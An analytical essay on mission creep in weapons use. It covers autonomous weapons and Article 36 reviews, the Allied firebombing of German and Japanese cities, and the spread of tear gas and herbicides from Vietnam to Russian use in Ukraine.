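# Mission creep in weapons: use beyond the intended targets, and what happens when command checks weaken

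## How weapons outgrow their intended use, and what restrains them

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an operation, or of a weapon's role, beyond its original purpose. The phrase comes from press coverage of Somalia in 1993. Washington Post columnist Jim Hoagland used it that April and again in July, when he warned of mission creep in the Somali operation. American troops had landed in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine, and the United Nations then took over with wider aims. In June 1993 the militia of Mohamed Farrah Aidid killed about two dozen Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Security Council called for the arrest of those responsible. By the autumn, American special forces were hunting Aidid and his lieutenants in Mogadishu. No one had planned a manhunt when the troops were first sent, but each step led to the next. Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle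 in the city that October.

The use of a weapon can expand in much the same way. A weapon's intended use consists of the targets, setting and manner of operation that its designers, testers and approving officials had in mind. An operation usually has a written mandate that critics can compare with events, but a weapon's intended use is spread across design requirements, test reports, legal opinions and training manuals. Many of these are secret, so outsiders, and sometimes insiders, easily miss a departure from the intended use. People who use a weapon in a new way are often just solving an immediate problem with what they have. Infantry have long fired anti-tank missiles at bunkers, for example, and few people object. Such an extension is not wrong or unlawful in itself, but the weapon's original tests and approvals may not cover it.

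Militaries extend a weapon's use in three ways, often in combination. They may turn it on a new kind of target, as when Russian crews fire anti-ship missiles at Ukrainian cities. They may also use it in a new setting. The US Navy designed the air-defence system on the cruiser Vincennes for fleet battles in the open ocean, but in 1988 the ship was operating in the Persian Gulf, beneath civilian air traffic, when its crew shot down an airliner. Finally, commanders may lower the threshold for firing by requiring less certainty about who the target is, accepting more civilian deaths, or letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes. American drone crews who began by hunting known terrorist leaders later also struck men whose names they did not know, based on how those men behaved.

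The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, sees this drift in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC (2026) reports a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, they use them. It also warned officials who discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that autonomous weapons for use against people could spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

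### The steps of a deliberate strike

Most of the restraints on a weapon are in the procedure that leads up to firing it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes target selection as stages that progressively narrow a pool of candidates. Armed forces differ in their terms and in the order of the stages. On the American pattern, a deliberate strike, which a staff plans in advance rather than in response to a target that suddenly appears, runs roughly as follows.

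1. Nomination. An analyst or a subordinate headquarters proposes a target and assembles a file on it: what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy, and what its destruction would achieve.
2. Vetting. Intelligence staff check that the file is accurate and current. A barracks in an old photograph may have become a block of flats.
3. No-strike check. Staff compare the location with a list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. A place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, but removing it from the list takes a decision of its own, normally at a senior level.
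4. Estimate of civilian harm. Planners pick a weapon, a fuse and a time of day, and estimate how many civilians the blast and fragments would reach. If the number is too high they try a smaller weapon or another hour.
5. Legal advice. A military lawyer tells the commander whether the strike would be lawful and whether it fits the orders in force. The lawyer advises and the commander decides.
6. Approval. A commander with the necessary authority approves the strike, refuses it, or passes it upwards.
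7. Firing. The crew confirm that they have positive identification, meaning the required degree of certainty that this is the lawful target, and look for civilians who have come into the area. They must break off if the picture has changed.
8. Assessment. Analysts establish what the weapon hit, whether it worked, and whether civilians died.

Rules of engagement apply throughout this sequence. They are orders in which a military authority tells its forces when, where, how and against whom they may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for political reasons or out of caution, but they cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. At nomination, they determine which classes of target may be attacked. When civilian harm is estimated, they may limit how much is acceptable. At approval, they specify which rank can authorize the strike, and strikes with higher expected harm usually go to higher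 commanders. At the moment of firing, they define how sure the crew must be. Commanders exercise their authority mainly at approval. After that, they can still call the strike off, but this power depends on the communications that carry the order.

A commander can widen a weapon's use in an afternoon by rewriting the rules of engagement, though this normally leaves an order that investigators can later find. Vetting, the no-strike check and the assessment depend on enough staff, current records and time. They can weaken without any change of orders if the files get older, or if nominations double while the number of people checking them stays the same.

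Some crews have no time for eight steps of checking. A ship's crew that sees an aircraft closing in has minutes, perhaps seconds, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand, in the rules, the training and the machine's settings. An autonomous weapon is the extreme case, because all human checking may end when someone activates it.

### The law, and the review of new weapons

The procedure rests on three duties of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Distinction obliges attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and only if destroying it at that time offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by nature. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*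 (2025) gives the example of a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which qualifies by use while it carries soldiers to the front and stops qualifying when that use ends. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attack is judged by what the attacker should have expected at the moment of decision, and there is no numerical threshold for "excessive". Precaution obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to suspend the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed.

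All these duties depend on circumstances, so the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The ICRC distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which nobody could aim properly even in normal use, from indiscriminate attacks with otherwise acceptable weapons. Activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack.

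Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires another check much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider its normal or expected use but need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

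It is less clear what happens when the use changes after the review. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including when the change comes about through machine learning. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, similarly provides that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it will have.

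Neither formula clearly covers an unmodified weapon that a commander uses against a new kind of target or moves to a new place. Article 36 arguably covers it anyway, because the article applies to new *methods* of warfare as well as new weapons, and a new way of using an old weapon can amount to a new method. But a government that doesn't want to review the weapon again can reply that the commander's duty of precaution already governs the new use. A lower threshold for firing is even harder to bring under Article 36, because the threshold is normally a matter for the rules of engagement, which a commander can change without consulting the people who reviewed the weapon.

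The article does not bind the United States, which has not ratified the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own regulations. According to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, American reviewers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes those tests, they assess how the military proposes to use it and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. These recommendations are probably the most useful part of the review for preventing mission creep, because they put the intended use into orders that soldiers read. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 ties the review to an intended acquisition or modification, so it is again unclear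 whether a change of target alone would require one.

Turkey, also outside the Protocol, told the expert group in September 2026 that it would conduct legal reviews only in accordance with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Russell Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) examines, among other questions, whether Article 36 is customary law and therefore binds states outside the Protocol.

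### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, then sensor readings trigger the strike. The user generally does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The weapon need not contain artificial intelligence. Landmines meet the definition, as do some ship-defence guns and some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle an area until they or their operators find a target. The definition excludes decision-support systems, which find or recommend targets for people to approve.

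The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood accept it as a base but find it far too broad for most purposes, since it puts landmines and missile interceptors in the same class as the most advanced AI-driven weapons. Their paper also contains a case of mission creep within a single flight. A commander may send out missile-armed drones purely for reconnaissance, then switch them to striking when they find enemy positions. If the definition depended on the purpose of the deployment, the same drones would be autonomous weapons for only part of the flight.

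The UN expert group chose a test based on capability. Its report, adopted on 4 September 2026, covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. According to the UN transcript, the chair said that neither the designers' purpose nor the system's main job decides whether the wording covers it, and that the group had considered and declined proposals of that kind. A state therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by pointing to the modest job it originally had. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari objects that in a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the parts that make up "the weapon" can change from one engagement to the next. A sensor that is not itself a weapon might count as a component because its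 data *may* be used in an attack, and might then need its own legal review.

Every autonomous weapon works from a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack. The fullest treatment of these profiles is a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit with the same name as the treaty provision. His simplest example is the anti-personnel mine, which typically has a profile of "weight greater than 10 kg", while an anti-vehicle mine might have one of more than 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also fit its profile. A profile only approximates what its designers intended, and the mismatch is more likely to get someone killed the longer the weapon stays active and the more kinds of object it meets.

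Moyes also considers a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Testers who tried it only on armoured vehicles might tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles. On a road with civilian traffic, it would also strike cars and buses, so a commander who relied on the test could not judge whether an attack was lawful. Profiles built through machine learning make this problem worse, because features that a human would not notice may trigger a false match.

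This could also create a loophole in weapons reviews. A government could argue that a weapon that rewrites its own target profile in the field has not changed, because the original review accepted its ability to do so. Moyes thinks this would gut the review process. That seems right, since what counts as a target is one of the most important things for a review to cover.

### What a new setting does to the error rate

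Moyes points out that with the engine-heat weapon, the chance that a single shot hits a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. In it, a classifier (software that sorts objects into hostile and harmless) detects 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones as hostile.

A classifier that flags 95% of hostile objects and 5% of harmless ones raises a larger share of false alarms where fewer objects are hostile. If half of 10,000 objects are hostile, it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 hostile ones and 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. If it is moved to a place where 1 object in 100 is hostile, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile objects and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are right. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are hostile,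 the share of alarms that are right is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). With 1 hostile object in 10, that share is 68%.

The weapon itself works as before, and testers would measure the same 95% and 5% rates. Only the setting has changed. For 95% of alarms to be correct again in the new setting, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.05%.

Extending the weapon to a new kind of target creates a different problem: the two percentages may no longer hold, because testers measured them on something else. Lowering the threshold for firing changes both. Suppose a commander who wants to miss fewer enemies resets the classifier to catch 99% of hostile objects, and it now also flags 20% of harmless ones. If half the objects are hostile, 83% of alarms are still correct, and the change may look reasonable, but if only 1 in 100 is hostile, fewer than 5%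 of alarms are correct.

A person who examines each alarm before a strike can catch the errors. But a crew trained in the original setting, where 19 alarms in 20 were right, had good reason to trust the machine. In the new setting, they face about five false alarms for each true one, with the same screen and the same time to decide.

The ICRC wants states to limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over how wide an area and against how many targets, and to keep them away from civilians altogether. These figures support such limits largely regardless of how good the software is. If a commander confines the weapon to a stretch of sea without merchant traffic, it will encounter few harmless objects and therefore raise few false alarms.

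## Bombers built for precision attack and used to burn cities, 1941–1945

The British and American air forces both planned to fight the Second World War by bombing selected factories, docks and railways, but by the end both were burning whole cities. In Britain, the Air Ministry ordered the change in writing. Who decided what is harder to establish for the American war against Japan, and historians disagree about whether the air force drifted into burning cities or had planned it all along.

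### Britain: the Butt Report and the area-bombing directive

Royal Air Force crews bombed mostly at night, because German fighters shot down too many of them by day. Early in the war, Bomber Command relied almost entirely on crews' reports of what they had hit. It then began fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell. In August 1941, David Bensusan-Butt, an economist on the staff of Churchill's scientific adviser, compared the crews' claims with about 650 of these photographs from 100 raids in June and July.

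Butt asked how many aircraft had come within five miles of the target, a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking, only about one in three came that close, according to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*. Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), a blog about the campaign, puts the figure at one in four over Germany, one in ten over the industrial Ruhr, and one in fifteen on moonless or hazy nights. Of all the aircraft sent out, including those that never bombed, one in five came within five miles. Churchill wrote to Charles Portal, the head of the air force, that "perhaps three-quarters of our bombs go astray". Portal replied that the weather had been poor and that Butt had covered only a tenth of Bomber Command's flights. Both points were reasonable, but even if the true figures were twice as good, most crews would still have missed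 their factories by miles.

The Air Ministry responded by choosing targets large enough for the crews to hit. On 14 February 1942, it ordered that the "primary objective of your operations" should now be "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular of the industrial workers" (*Area bombing*, a page on a Second World War history site). It also authorised Bomber Command to use its forces "without restriction", which referred to effort, since the command had been under orders to conserve its aircraft. World War Two Daily's *Saturday 14 February 1942* (2019) notes that further instructions on 15 February specified the built-up parts of cities. Arthur Harris, the commander most closely associated with the policy, took over Bomber Command only after the Air Ministry had issued the directive.

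Harris's first great success was Lübeck, an old port on the Baltic. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of an official history of the air war, says it was chosen because crews could find it easily, its defences were weak, and its timbered houses would burn. The directive had listed Lübeck as an alternative industrial objective. On the night of 28–29 March 1942, 234 aircraft attacked it, destroying 1,425 buildings and severely damaging 1,976 more. Over 90% of these were homes. A month later, four raids on Rostock destroyed 70% of the old town, but the city's Heinkel aircraft works returned to full production within three days.

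Some officers objected. John Slessor, who handled policy on the air staff, complained that the directive made civilian morale the primary object, and that only three of its 29 priority targets had any direct connection with the German aircraft industry. Analysts who studied German raids on Hull and Birmingham found that the raids had reduced production by no more than 5%. Another analyst had concluded from the bombing of Bristol that workers' morale was more vulnerable than factories, but he withdrew that conclusion when he saw how quickly morale recovered. Portal and Harris kept to the policy anyway, though the written directive had given critics a specific order to challenge.

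### Why the B-29 failed over Japan

American commanders held to precision bombing for longer, at least officially. In 1940 Henry Arnold, the head of the army's air arm, called the use of incendiaries against cities "contrary to our national policy of attacking only military objectives", as quoted in William Ralph's *Improvised Destruction* (2006). Over Germany, however, cloud hid the ground about half the time. From late 1943, American crews bombed through it with radar that could show a town but not a factory. Only about 4% of the bombs fell within a mile of the aiming point, according to Thomas Searle's *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers* (2002). In at least 69 large raids, commanders designated the "city area" as the target. In others they named the rail yards, usually in the centre of town, and loaded many incendiaries, which burn houses effectively but do little damage to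 rail yards.

Arnold hoped to do better with the B-29, a new Boeing bomber that cost about $3 billion to develop and build, around 50 percent more than the atomic bomb. Its pressurised cabin let it fly above 30,000 feet, out of reach of most Japanese guns and fighters. It was meant to attack by day, in formation, and hit individual factories with the Norden bombsight. Arnold ordered 250 of them in 1941, before a prototype had flown. He also wanted an air force independent of the army, and believed the B-29 could prove the case for one.

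In November 1944, 111 B-29s took off from the Mariana Islands to bomb the Musashino aircraft-engine plant near Tokyo. Ralph reports that 23 dropped out with fuel or mechanical trouble and only 24 bombed the plant, damaging 1% of it. At bombing height the crews met the jet stream, a high-altitude wind no one had prepared them for. A 140 mph tailwind pushed them over the target at 445 mph, too fast for accurate aim. The bombsight could not correct for such a wind when they flew across it, and flying into it slowed them so much that anti-aircraft gunners had plenty of time to hit them. On many other days cloud covered the target, and the B-29s' engines repeatedly caught fire.

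By 5 March 1945, the B-29s had failed against the Musashino plant eight times. *Urban Area Attacks*, a chapter of the official air force history, records that on the missions after 19 January, between 0 and 17% of bombs fell within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. By then Arnold had replaced the commander in the Marianas, Haywood Hansell, who had helped write the precision doctrine, with Curtis LeMay. LeMay also began with precision raids, and his results were even worse. In February, navy dive-bombers badly damaged the plant. Arnold, who was in Florida recovering from a heart attack, read about it in the press and wrote that his service must set aside its reasons for not sending more bombers.

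### What LeMay changed

On the night of 9–10 March 1945, LeMay sent 334 B-29s to burn a residential district of Tokyo, a mission that differed in almost every way from the precision attacks the aircraft was built for.

| | Intended use | Tokyo raid |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 30,000 feet | 4,900 to 9,200 feet |
| Time | day | night |
| Flying | in formation | singly |
| Protection | height and machine guns | darkness and surprise |
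| Bombs | mainly high explosive | incendiaries |
| Target | a single factory | about 12 square miles of city |

Flying low solved most of the B-29's problems. The bombers stayed below the jet stream and much of the cloud, strained their engines less, and burned less fuel. LeMay also sent them without ammunition and, according to Ralph and Searle, without guns or gunners. Searle estimates that the saved weight and fuel doubled the bomb load, to about six tons per aircraft. Some of LeMay's anti-aircraft experts thought flying over Tokyo at 5,000 or 6,000 feet would be suicidal. LeMay, who had fought over Germany, judged that Japan's guns and night fighters were much less dangerous than Germany's.

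Incendiaries also made accuracy less important, because crews only had to drop enough of them close together for the small fires to merge. The leading aircraft dropped napalm bombs to start fires that would tie up the fire engines. The rest scattered clusters of small oil bombs, at a planned density of at least 8,333 per square mile, on an area with about 103,000 people per square mile.

The city's fire chief said the fires were out of control within 30 minutes. They destroyed 15.8 square miles. Police counted 267,171 buildings destroyed, just over a million people homeless and 83,793 dead. Searle considers this death toll almost certainly too low, and Ralph puts it at roughly 100,000. The Americans lost 14 bombers. Within a fortnight LeMay had also burned parts of Osaka, Kobe and, twice, Nagoya, and had run out of incendiaries.

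### What LeMay cleared with his superiors

LeMay already had authority to attack cities. On 6 April 1944, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had approved Japan's urban industrial areas as targets. On 19 February 1945, Arnold made fire attacks on selected cities the second priority, after precision attacks on engine factories. He named Tokyo among the primary targets for days when crews had to bomb by radar. He also ordered a large test raid on Nagoya, which LeMay moved to Tokyo for tactical reasons. On 7 March, at a conference at Admiral Nimitz's headquarters, LeMay's command agreed to begin its heaviest possible strikes on Japan's main island two days later, ahead of the invasion of Okinawa.

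LeMay decided on the new tactics himself and issued the orders on 8 March. According to *Urban Area Attacks*, Arnold heard of the plan only the day before the raid. Lauris Norstad, Arnold's chief of staff, arrived on Guam the same day, received a briefing, and told a press officer in Washington to expect what might be "an outstanding show". LeMay later said he had asked Norstad whether Arnold would accept the risk, and that Norstad would not commit himself.

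Searle goes further and writes that LeMay concealed the change of tactics from his superiors. In *Firebombing of Japan*, the historian Conrad Crane says that LeMay timed his report to arrive on a day when Arnold was away, so that Arnold learned of the plan from the news of its success. These accounts are compatible if the message reached Washington but not Arnold. LeMay said he wanted to protect Arnold from blame, but Crane and Searle suspect that he also feared a veto. If so, the objection would probably have been the danger to the bombers, since Arnold and the Joint Chiefs had already accepted attacks on cities.

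The chain of command above LeMay was unusually short. Arnold had arranged for the B-29 force to report directly to the Joint Chiefs, with himself as their agent, so that regional commanders such as Nimitz and MacArthur could not divert the bombers to their own campaigns. The arrangement also left fewer people in a position to question how Arnold used the bombers.

Civilian leaders hardly took part in the decision. In October 1944 Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to President Roosevelt, wrote to Arnold that someone at a high level would have to decide the humanitarian question. Ralph found no record that Arnold put the question to anyone above him. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had his assistant secretary's promise that there would be only precision bombing in Japan. On 1 June 1945, nearly three months after the Tokyo raid, Stimson asked Arnold for the facts. Arnold replied that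 Japanese industry was dispersed and that the air force was trying to keep civilian casualties down. Stimson then forbade the air force to bomb one city, Kyoto, without his permission. It obeyed, so he could probably have protected other cities too. After the war, presidents kept the decision to use atomic weapons for themselves, but no president had made such a decision about the fire raids.

### Drift or plan?

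Ralph argues that the campaign grew by improvisation. Arnold demanded results without saying how to get them, LeMay found a method that produced spectacular photographs, and no one above them stopped it. Ralph was answering Searle, who had argued four years earlier that the air force had been planning since 1943 to burn Japanese cities, and that LeMay merely found a way to make the plan work.

The documents strongly support Searle on how the campaign began. In October 1943 air force intelligence officers divided 20 Japanese cities into zones by how easily they would burn, and 17 months later LeMay attacked Tokyo's most flammable zone. On 9 May 1944 the Committee of Operations Analysts, a panel of officers and civilian experts that advised Arnold on targets, recommended a general fire attack in March 1945, when the weather would be favourable, if enough bombers were available. *Perdition*,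 an article about another Tokyo fire raid, also describes plans for a spring campaign against Tokyo and five other cities. In November 1944, when Norstad suggested bombing the Imperial Palace, Arnold replied "Not at this time" and added "Later destroy the whole city."

Civilian deaths were part of the plan. When the Joint Chiefs approved urban targets, they endorsed a paper that counted "the dislocation of labor by casualty" among the intended effects. In September 1944, a colonel told a committee meeting that its members were intrigued by the possibility of "complete chaos in six cities killing 584 000 people". The Committee of Operations Analysts' *Economic Effects of Successful Area Attacks on Six Japanese Cities* (1944) dates from the same month.

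Searle also doubts that the change of commander mattered much. Hansell sent B-29s on a night fire raid against Tokyo on 29 November 1944, and two of his first nine missions against Japan were area raids, about the same share as LeMay's two out of eight. Ralph thinks Hansell would have resisted a full campaign of such raids, and Hansell's protest in December, when Norstad asked for a large fire raid on Nagoya, supports this view. But Hansell still carried out a fire raid on Nagoya on 3 January, so he would probably have obeyed further orders of this kind.

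Ralph is right that approving a target list is not the same as ordering an attack. Arnold set no timetable, and there were not enough incendiaries in the Marianas to burn even the first six cities. But Arnold's directive of 19 February already called for fire attacks on named cities, and only the low-level night method was new, so it is too strong to attribute the campaign solely to the commander in the field.

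The campaign spread far beyond the plan. The analysts expected a few weeks of fire raids on six cities, followed by a return to precision bombing. One of them, Charles Hitch, said that only those six would give a very important return. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the bombing's results, later counted 66 cities attacked this way, in a passage quoted in *Ghost Metropolis*. Ralph counts 67. The Survey's 66 cities received 128,000 of the 160,300 tons of bombs dropped on Japan.

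The first five raids had burned nearly 32 square miles for the loss of 22 bombers, so the air force had little reason to stop when it reached the end of the list. Its industrial justification had meanwhile weakened. Planners had argued that Japanese families made war goods in small home workshops, but the survey concluded after the war that such work had almost disappeared by 1944. The naval blockade had also left many larger plants without raw materials.

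The plans had changed gradually. The committee's *History of the Organization and Operations of the Committee of Operations Analysts* records that its first study, of Germany in December 1942, left out targets better suited to area bombing. In November 1943 the committee listed Japan's urban areas as one of six unranked target systems, and by October 1944 it ranked them second of three. Searle rightly says that these steps were not hidden, but mission creep can happen openly when a series of approved plans leads to a campaign that no one had approved as a whole.

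In June 1945, directors of the Strategic Bombing Survey, who had just come from Germany's bombed cities, advised Arnold to attack transport rather than cities. Arnold chose LeMay's plan to burn 25 smaller cities. The survey's directors kept arguing their case, and a directive of 25 July moved urban areas down to fourth priority. According to Ralph, the directive made almost no difference to what the bombers attacked.

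## Tear gas and herbicides in combat, from Vietnam to Ukraine

CS, the most widely used tear gas, is a fine powder that burns the eyes, nose and throat. Outdoors, its effects usually fade within half an hour. It is named after Ben Corson and Roger Stoughton, the American chemists who first made it in 1928. British government scientists developed it in the 1950s for breaking up riots. The herbicides used in the Vietnam War also had civilian origins. American farmers sprayed the same main ingredients on weeds. American officials did not regard tear gas or herbicides as chemical weapons, which made it easier to bring both into the war and then to find new uses for them.

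### Herbicides, from roadsides to rice fields

President Kennedy approved the spraying on 30 November 1961. Aircrews were to start by clearing vegetation along important roads, where guerrillas laid ambushes. They could then destroy food crops, but only if the people who depended on those crops had somewhere else to live and other food. Flights began in January 1962. That October Kennedy allowed a limited trial against crops. By 1964 Washington had delegated the approval of crop missions, which had first gone to the president, to the American ambassador in Saigon.

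By the time the spraying ended in 1971, aircraft had spread about 19 million gallons of herbicide, most of it on forest and roughly a tenth on crops. Kennedy's condition about alternative food lapsed as the spraying expanded. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, concluded in 1967 that the crop missions hurt villagers far more than guerrillas, who mostly found food elsewhere.

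*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a review by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group for the US National Security Council, reported that defoliants had proved effective in clearing the sides of roads, canals and rivers and the ground around camps. It also mentioned missions against crops in Vietnam and Laos, but did not say they had been effective.

### Tear gas, from crowds to bunkers

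South Vietnamese troops began using American-supplied tear gas in combat in December 1964. When the press reported it the following March, American officials said the gas was humane because, if fighters mixed with civilians, soldiers could clear a village without shooting into it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told reporters that he expected troops to use it only for riot control and in similar situations.

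That expectation held for about six months. In September 1965 Leon Utter, a Marine battalion commander, had his men use tear gas in bunkers and tunnels where he believed fighters were hiding among women and children. Utter had not asked for clearance, but his reason was similar to the one Rusk had given, and he kept his command. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, then sought wider authority to use tear gas, and in November the Joint Chiefs of Staff left its use to his discretion.

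In February 1966, helicopters dropped large numbers of tear-gas grenades on a suspected enemy position shortly before B-52s bombed it. The gas was supposed to drive men out of the bunkers that would have protected them from the bombs. This reversed the original justification for tear gas, which police use on a crowd so that they do not have to shoot, letting people run away. The soldiers used it to make their bombs and bullets more effective by forcing men into the open. The chemical and its immediate effects on the body were the same in both cases, but whether it saved lives depended on what the soldiers did to the people who came out.

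The army also developed forms of CS that a police force would hardly need, such as a water-resistant powder that could keep a tunnel unusable for weeks. By the end of the decade it had bought around 7,000 tons of CS. Of the $95 million the Pentagon requested for chemical-warfare purchases in the 1970 budget year, $57 million was for riot-control agents and the weapons to deliver them, and none was for lethal agents.

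The rules on who could approve these uses were thin. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group found no comprehensive document on national policy. The only public statement by a president was Franklin Roosevelt's promise in 1943 not to be the first to use "poisonous or noxious gases", and no American spokesman had ever officially defined those words. Pentagon policy required the president's approval for all chemical and biological weapons except riot-control agents and herbicides, and President Johnson had reaffirmed that the Joint Chiefs could authorize tear gas in Vietnam. Once officials had put tear gas in a separate category, they could extend its use from riot control to bunkers and bombing raids without returning to the president each time.

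### Executive Order 11850

President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons in November 1969. He left tear gas and herbicides out of the pledge, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). In August 1970 he sent the Senate the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against poison gas, which the United States had signed but never ratified. His administration read it as permitting both agents. Most governments disagreed, as a United Nations vote of 80 to 3 had shown the previous December. The Senate's foreign relations committee would not proceed on Nixon's reading.

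Meanwhile, the Pentagon had suspended the use of Agent Orange, the main herbicide, after researchers found that one of its ingredients caused birth defects in laboratory animals. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) shows that officials were still discussing whether to keep the suspension and had ordered a study of policy on tear gas and herbicides after Vietnam.

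President Ford ended the deadlock by giving up most wartime uses as a matter of policy, without conceding that the Protocol forbade them. Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation on American bases and around their immediate defensive perimeters. He renounced the first use of riot-control agents except "in defensive military modes to save lives", and gave four examples:

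- controlling riots, including riots by prisoners of war, in areas under direct American control;
- responding when an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack, if the gas can reduce civilian casualties;
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the combat zone from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

The order also required the secretary of defence to prohibit any use of either agent in war without the president's advance approval. This took the decision back from the Joint Chiefs and field commanders.

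The second example is close to the case that Rusk and his colleagues made in 1965. Ford therefore kept the original purpose but excluded the later uses that had grown out of it, since gassing a bunker so that aircraft can bomb the occupants is not a defensive way to save lives. The words "such as" before the examples mean that the list is not exhaustive. A lawyer could argue that clearing a cave with gas saves the lives of the attacking troops, but under the order someone would have to persuade the president of this beforehand.

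A later president can normally revoke an executive order, but Ford's has lasted partly because the Senate protected it. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, its conditions barred the president from altering or eliminating the order. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, complained to a congressional committee that the rules on riot-control agents were a straitjacket.

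### A ban in war, but not in policing

The Convention dates from January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997, according to the U.S. Code. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. In a separate clause, each member state agrees not to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". The Convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble.

The negotiators had two good reasons to ban a gas that rarely kills by itself. The first was that soldiers under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from lethal gas, so they may respond with lethal gas. Armies in the First World War began with irritants and had moved on to chlorine by April 1915. The second was that forces in Vietnam had used tear gas to expose people to bombs and gunfire.

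Neither reason applies to a riot. The crowd cannot retaliate with nerve gas, people can usually run away, and the police might otherwise fire bullets. Many governments would also have refused a treaty that banned their police from using tear gas. The Convention therefore permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", provided that a state holds only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. It does not define "method of warfare", so some cases are doubtful, such as soldiers facing a riot in occupied territory, but gassing a manned trench is clearly a method of warfare.

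This exemption makes the ban much harder to police than the ban on nerve agents. A member state may not keep a single nerve-gas shell as a weapon, so finding one proves a violation, but finding a warehouse full of tear-gas grenades does not. States have to tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, which riot-control agents they hold, but not how much. Factories can keep making the grenades, and police and soldiers can keep training with them. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group recorded that during the Vietnam War the Pentagon bought its riot-control agents commercially, for both Southeast Asia and civil disturbances. Any army whose country still makes tear gas for its police can draw on the same kind of supply, and the main thing it lacks is permission to use the gas in combat.

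### What laboratories found in Ukraine

By November 2026, Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of these cases (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026)).

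Such attacks were not widespread in 2022. Ukrainian diplomats attribute the increase to Russia's failure to win quickly and to the arrival, in late 2023, of a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* (2026)). The RG-Vo is a metal canister about ten centimetres long that small drones can carry over a river and drop beside a dugout. Russian crews have also used small drones against civilians. Western intelligence services concluded that Russia used the gas to drive Ukrainian troops out of their trenches so that its forces could fire on them. American forces had used the gas for the same reason in 1966.

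The OPCW has tested samples from only a tiny fraction of these cases. Its three reports cover five incidents between September 2024 and February 2025, all at border-guard positions near the villages of Illinka and Mariivka in the Dnipropetrovsk region. In each case, two laboratories tested the samples independently, and they found CS or related compounds in all seven grenades.

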